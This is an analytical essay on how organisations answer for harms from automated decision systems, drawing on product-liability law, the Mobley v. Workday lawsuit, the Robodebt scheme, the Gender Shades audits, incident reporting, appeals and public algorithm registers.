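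Danaher's argument covers few of the failures that auditors find. The developers who used spending as a substitute for illness made an avoidable mistake, and no patient gains if they escape criticism for it. Königs's challenge is more serious, but it applies mainly to blame. An organisation that deserves no blame can still explain what its system did, compensate the people it harmed and change the system. If "answer for" in the first premise means doing these things, the premise is much harder to reject. The question is then whether an organisation can avoid doing them by meeting a legal duty.

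### When the law accepts compliance as an answer

Compliance can have several effects in court.

| Effect of compliance | What it means for the injured person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bar to suit | The court dismisses the claim, however strong the evidence of harm | Some US claims against makers of medical devices with full federal approval |
| Complete defence | The company avoids liability if it proves certain facts | In the EU, a product that was defective because the law required the defective feature |
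| Presumption | The court assumes the product was not at fault unless the injured person shows otherwise | Texas, for products that met mandatory federal safety standards |
| Evidence of care | The court considers compliance along with everything else | Most US product liability cases |

Complying with a safety regulation usually does not rule out liability. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation was meant to reduce, but a product that complies may still be defective because the regulation may set only a minimum. California's new law on AI verifiers treats voluntary audits in much the same way.

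A rule that bars lawsuits supports the fourth premise far more strongly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during a procedure to open an artery. The US Supreme Court held that the patient could not sue under state law for a faulty design, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after its most demanding review. Patients may still be able to sue if the maker broke the federal requirements. A reasonable argument for the rule is that a jury sees only the injured patient, whereas the regulator also considers patients whom the device helps. But the regulator decides before most of the evidence exists, and relies largely on information from the maker.

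The rule does not cover every approved device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the agency had cleared only because it was substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI medical devices have reached the US market by this easier route, so their makers generally cannot rely on *Riegel*.

Some laws also bar defenses other than compliance. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims. This prevents employers there from blaming the computer, which is one of the barriers on Nissenbaum's list.

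### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is about to apply something close to Nissenbaum's remedy. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

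Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Meeting the rule does not create the opposite presumption. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. In the sepsis example, the provider could not end the case by producing its conformity assessment. The family could argue that hospital software should handle a late blood test, or at least warn staff that the data was missing.

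Under other provisions, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after sale from software updates under their control.

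Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, but only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software sold by itself. A patient's rights may therefore depend on when the provider put its software on the market, as with the AI Act's exemption for existing systems.

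The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A patient harmed when an alert system fails might therefore win compensation, while a job applicant rejected by a biased tool would have to rely on other laws.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped some people who need to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. But a claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could have used that presumption only after showing that the provider had broken one of certain requirements in the AI Act. A provider that met them all would have avoided the presumption but could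 still have been sued. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claimants must rely on national rules, which vary.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing who answers for discrimination when one company builds a hiring tool and many others use it. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. He claims its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age or disability. Workday denies making any of the decisions.

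The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If that theory succeeds, a provider cannot escape liability just because its customers do the hiring.

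In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim together. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she saw the central issue as whether the system had a disparate impact on them, meaning that it disadvantaged them regardless of intent. Evidence common to all the applicants could settle that issue even if employers gave the system's recommendations different weights. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when enforcing civil rights law, which leaves more disparate-impact enforcement to private lawsuits like this one.

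The applicants have had trouble getting evidence. On 29 May 2026 the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the customers own that data under Workday's contracts (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The court also protected Workday's internal bias tests as confidential legal advice, because the company's lawyers had selected the data for them. A provider can therefore test its tool through its lawyers and keep the results from the people suing it.

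On 22 June Judge Lin let claims against Workday under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so the claims against Workday do not depend on whether its customers are liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that on 6 July the judge also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

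The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed letting applicants sue as nationwide classes, which it said could include millions of people. Workday also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argued that two different companies had built the three disputed features, that each employer decided whether to switch them on, and that there was no evidence the software had scored or screened most of those who joined. Those who joined reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The applicants' expert had not analysed age because the data the applicants had obtained did not include it.

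Workday is using the problem of many hands as a legal defence. It is right that a rejection does not prove its software was involved, since employers also reject people without it. But hundreds of separate employers may hold the records that could show whether it was. If the judge breaks up the group, each applicant would have to pursue those records alone, which few could afford. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

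### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated rule, not machine learning, but it is relevant here because investigators have traced in unusual detail who knew what. The scheme began in 2015 and aimed to recover welfare payments, going back to 2010, from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that their reported earnings were correct or repay money.

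Someone might earn A$26,000 in half a year of work, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and claim benefits in the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The system would average the income over the whole year and wrongly infer that the person had failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Finding payslips to disprove this could be difficult years later. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the official inquiry as finding "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts.

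In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging was both inaccurate and unlawful. The Department of Social Services had legal advice in 2014 that using averages in this way might be inconsistent with welfare law, but the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that it complied with the law, and the scheme, which had been paused for improvements, resumed. It continued until November 2019, shortly after the government's own senior lawyer advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Judging by figures in the Australian Government's response to the inquiry, about four-fifths of the reviews took place under programmes that started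 in early 2017 or later. The mistaken finding of compliance helped keep the scheme going while it reached most of the people it affected.

The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging, repaid the money it had collected and settled a class action. Individual officials faced few consequences. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the Commission found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials preparing the 2015 proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial.

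The main failure in Robodebt was therefore that nobody held the responsible people to account in time. The case doesn't fit the third premise, because some officials failed in their duties. It doesn't fit Matthias's account either, because the rule was easy to understand and some of the people involved knew about its legal problem. Responsibility was harder to trace because it was spread across two departments, their lawyers and several ministers, but investigators still identified particular acts by particular people.

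Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern powers that might have exposed the problem earlier or brought consequences later. The commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and the publication of rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An expert with one casual worker's payslips could have shown that averaging gave wrong answers. The legal advice was harder to obtain, so the commission also recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information. Because officials may leave before anyone discovers what they did, it recommended making clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads.

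## Ways of holding organisations to account besides compliance

Outside investigations, incident reports, appeals by affected people and public registers can all hold an organisation to account for harm even if it broke no rule. Lawsuits can too, but they often take years.

### Outside investigation

In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Their study, Gender Shades, covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women, and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

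Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017, when the paper did not name the companies, and published the names in February 2018. Computer security researchers similarly give a company time to fix a flaw before publicising it. Naming several competitors at once also gave each company a reason not to fall behind the others.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same products in August 2018. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

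| Company | In Gender Shades? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

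IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Their results in 2018 resembled those of the named companies in 2017, which fits the idea that naming companies made the difference, but two companies measured once cannot prove it. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the study had affected it too.

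The improvement also covered only one task and one set of photographs. The companies did not have the photographs, but they could have tuned their products to similar ones because the published study contained enough information to rebuild the set. The US standards institute NIST later tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

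The companies and the auditors could also disagree about error rates. IBM reported 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only results in which its software was more than 99% confident.

### Which investigations lead to consequences

Journalists had the most impact of the kinds of auditor that Birhane and colleagues reviewed. The review covered two news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup. Their reporting contributed to the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an ad-targeting tool for housing.

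Specific audits tended to achieve more than general ones. Specificity mattered more than whether the audit came before or after launch, or whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company. When an auditor names a system, a fault and a remedy, the organisation has a definite finding to answer and campaigners have a definite change to demand. Critics said the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, was too general to support any demand. HireVue announced changes, including an end to its analysis of applicants' faces, only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

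This comparison probably overstates journalists' impact relative to academics', because Birhane and colleagues identified impact from audit reports and news stories, and newspapers are more likely than academics to publicise the results of their own work.

### Protecting outside investigators

Outside investigators take legal risks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. A small charity that cannot afford a lawyer may drop an investigation even if it would win in court.

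Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, food safety and health care. All these systems gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas people investigating AI products usually had to get access on their own. The researchers considered this lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing.

One proposal is a board to accredit and oversee auditors, who could include journalists, law firms and campaign groups as well as academics. Accredited auditors would get controlled access and some protection from lawsuits, but could lose their accreditation for selling a company's information or ignoring security rules. NIST already tests face recognition products through a standard software interface, so companies do not have to reveal their source code. The EU gives researchers studying large platforms a right of access, which meets part of the same need.

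The proposal rests mostly on evidence from other industries in the US. Accreditation would also let the board decide who may investigate, so companies would have a reason to lobby it to exclude their harshest critics. Unaccredited outsiders should therefore stay free to test products that anyone can use.

### Incident reporting

Investigators cannot examine every system, but incident reports can help them decide where to look. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about US nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections, and reports to a US vaccine database pointed to real safety problems.

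Reports are much less useful for measuring how common a problem is. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about problems with the streets. If they are also less likely to report harmful algorithms, a system that mainly harms them could produce few reports, and a regulator that prioritised inspections by the number of reports would inspect it last.

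The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported AI failures. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 of the database's cases from 2020 to 2026 for signs of the safeguards in two EU laws and a voluntary US framework. They coded the cases automatically, mostly by searching the reports for keywords.

In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, there was no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the EU AI Act requires. Organisations detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Outsiders, such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators, brought the other 456 to light. At least partial compliance with the monitoring duty was visible in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents and 5.3% of the others.

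The researchers suggest that organisations start with internal monitoring. This is sensible advice, but the contrast is weak evidence for it, for four reasons:

- **The measure is partly circular.** The researchers used the way an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring. An incident that an organisation detected itself was therefore likely to count as monitored.
- **Public reports rarely show internal records.** Only 0.4% of cases contained evidence of a data protection impact assessment. Some organisations may never have done one, but a journalist writing about a faulty system has little reason to mention it.
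- **The EU duties did not yet apply.** The monitoring rules for hiring tools and similar systems start in December 2027, and many of the cases may fall outside the Act altogether. A missing monitoring plan was not a breach of the law.
- **The database misses problems that organisations fixed early.** An organisation with good monitoring may correct a fault before anyone outside notices, and then the case never enters the database.

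The percentages are also based on few cases. At organisations with visible signs of monitoring, about 21 incidents were detected internally and 24 externally, so outsiders brought to light slightly more than half of them.

The study is better evidence of how much public knowledge of AI failures depends on outsiders. It also suggests that publicity can have consequences. In 57.5% of the cases, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, typically after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. Incidents that attracted no publicity may have ended differently.

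### Complaints and appeals

An audit measures how a system treats groups of people, so a system that appears fair can still wrongly refuse someone a benefit. That person needs a human to review the case. For an appeal to work, the organisation has to tell people about the decision and the reasons for it, and the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest some decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation may argue that the right does not apply because an employee made the final decision, even if the employee almost always follows the machine's recommendation.

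Governments publish little about how people can appeal decisions made with AI. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 entries from public lists of government AI covering 72 countries. Only the US federal inventory had a field for appeals, and agencies often left it blank. A blank could mean that an agency offers no appeal or that it did not record one. On average, agencies filled in 54.9% of the inventory's fields.

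People may also be unable to use an appeal process that exists. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs et al., 2026) studies a tool that a Dutch city uses to help decide who is eligible for welfare. The tool applies legal rules and does not learn from data. The city's register describes the complaints procedure, but when eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices mapped how the system worked, one hazard they identified was that people could be unable to contest wrong decisions. A group this small can identify a risk but cannot show how often it occurs.

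In the Netherlands, a municipal ombudsman can help people who are unable to resolve a problem with the city. The city council appoints the ombudsman, and the city must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. A group can also go to court. Birhane and colleagues describe a case in Idaho in which the ACLU won an order stopping the state's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The state had calculated the cuts with an algorithm.

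Individual appeals usually correct only a small share of errors. Suppose a benefits office rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Twenty of the wrongly rejected people appeal, as do ten who were rightly rejected. Reviewers overturn 15 of the wrongful rejections. Half of the 30 appeals have succeeded, but 85 wrongly rejected people still don't receive benefits.

The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of the system's error rate. In the example, 50% of appeals succeeded, but only 10% of the rejections were wrong. An office that made appeals harder might receive fewer of them and so appear to make fewer mistakes.

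Appeals are more useful when the office looks for the cause of each error. If several successful appeals involve people with irregular earnings, the office can search its records for similar cases and review them without waiting for complaints. This would have suited Robodebt, where the same faulty calculation affected many people.

### Public registers

People can't complain about a system or investigate it if they don't know it exists. A public register lists the systems an organisation uses and what they are for. New York City's hiring law was hard to study because it was unclear who used which tools, and a register could reduce that uncertainty. But according to the Global Index on Responsible AI (2026), only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their AI systems.

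The Netherlands launched a national algorithm register in December 2022. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) reports that by April 2026 more than 500 public bodies had listed over 1,300 algorithms. That total does not show how many algorithms are missing from the register. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025) that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing.

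*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) evaluated Dutch registers by interviewing 27 people and analysing 33 policy documents. It found that organisations chose what to disclose, and that the oversight authorities and watchdogs meant to use the registers did not find them useful. According to the same evaluation, as cited in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

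Nieuwenhuizen did find that the registers may benefit the organisations themselves. Filling in a register entry made officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Interviews can show that officials asked these questions, but not how often they changed or dropped a system as a result.

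Organisations may not register the systems that people most want to know about. Peljto and colleagues cite criticism that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki listed mostly uncontroversial uses and excluded welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The EU's database of high-risk systems will have a similar gap, because systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. There may be good reasons to keep some details from suspects, but people have few other ways of learning about these systems.

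Comparing lists can reveal omissions. Das and Guha checked the Dutch register's 1,507 entries against 168 Dutch entries in a separate European collection and could confirm only nine matches. Different names, dates and definitions may explain some of the mismatch, but researchers should not treat either list as complete.

Some organisations do not know which algorithms they have. *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, found that their inventories of algorithms were poor. Bits of Freedom and the data protection authority both want registration to be compulsory. Peljto and colleagues also cite a proposal that organisations should have to justify any missing information instead of leaving fields blank.

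### What these methods need from compliance rules

Gender Shades needed no help from the law because the companies sold access to their software and researchers could test it as customers. Most systems that make decisions about people are harder to reach. For example, a rejected job applicant who suspects a hiring tool of discrimination depends on rules at three points:

1. **Notice.** The applicant has to know that the employer used a tool. Few employers will volunteer this, so the law has to require it.
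2. **Logs.** A reviewer needs a record of the applicant's score, the settings and the version of the tool. Without one, neither an appeal nor an outside investigation can establish what happened.
3. **Inspection.** If the employer refuses to hand over the records, someone needs the power to demand them. Birhane and colleagues contrast Britain's data protection regulator, which can enforce the law and fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, with NIST, which can only recommend good practice.

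The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could leave a job applicant who learns of the tool after eight months without evidence. Lawmakers could avoid this by making employers keep logs until the deadline for bringing a discrimination claim has passed.

Outside investigation can improve official tests and standards. Raji and colleagues point out that, before Gender Shades, NIST's regular tests of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. NIST published such measurements in 2019, and Gender Shades also informed an industry standard for software that analyses faces.
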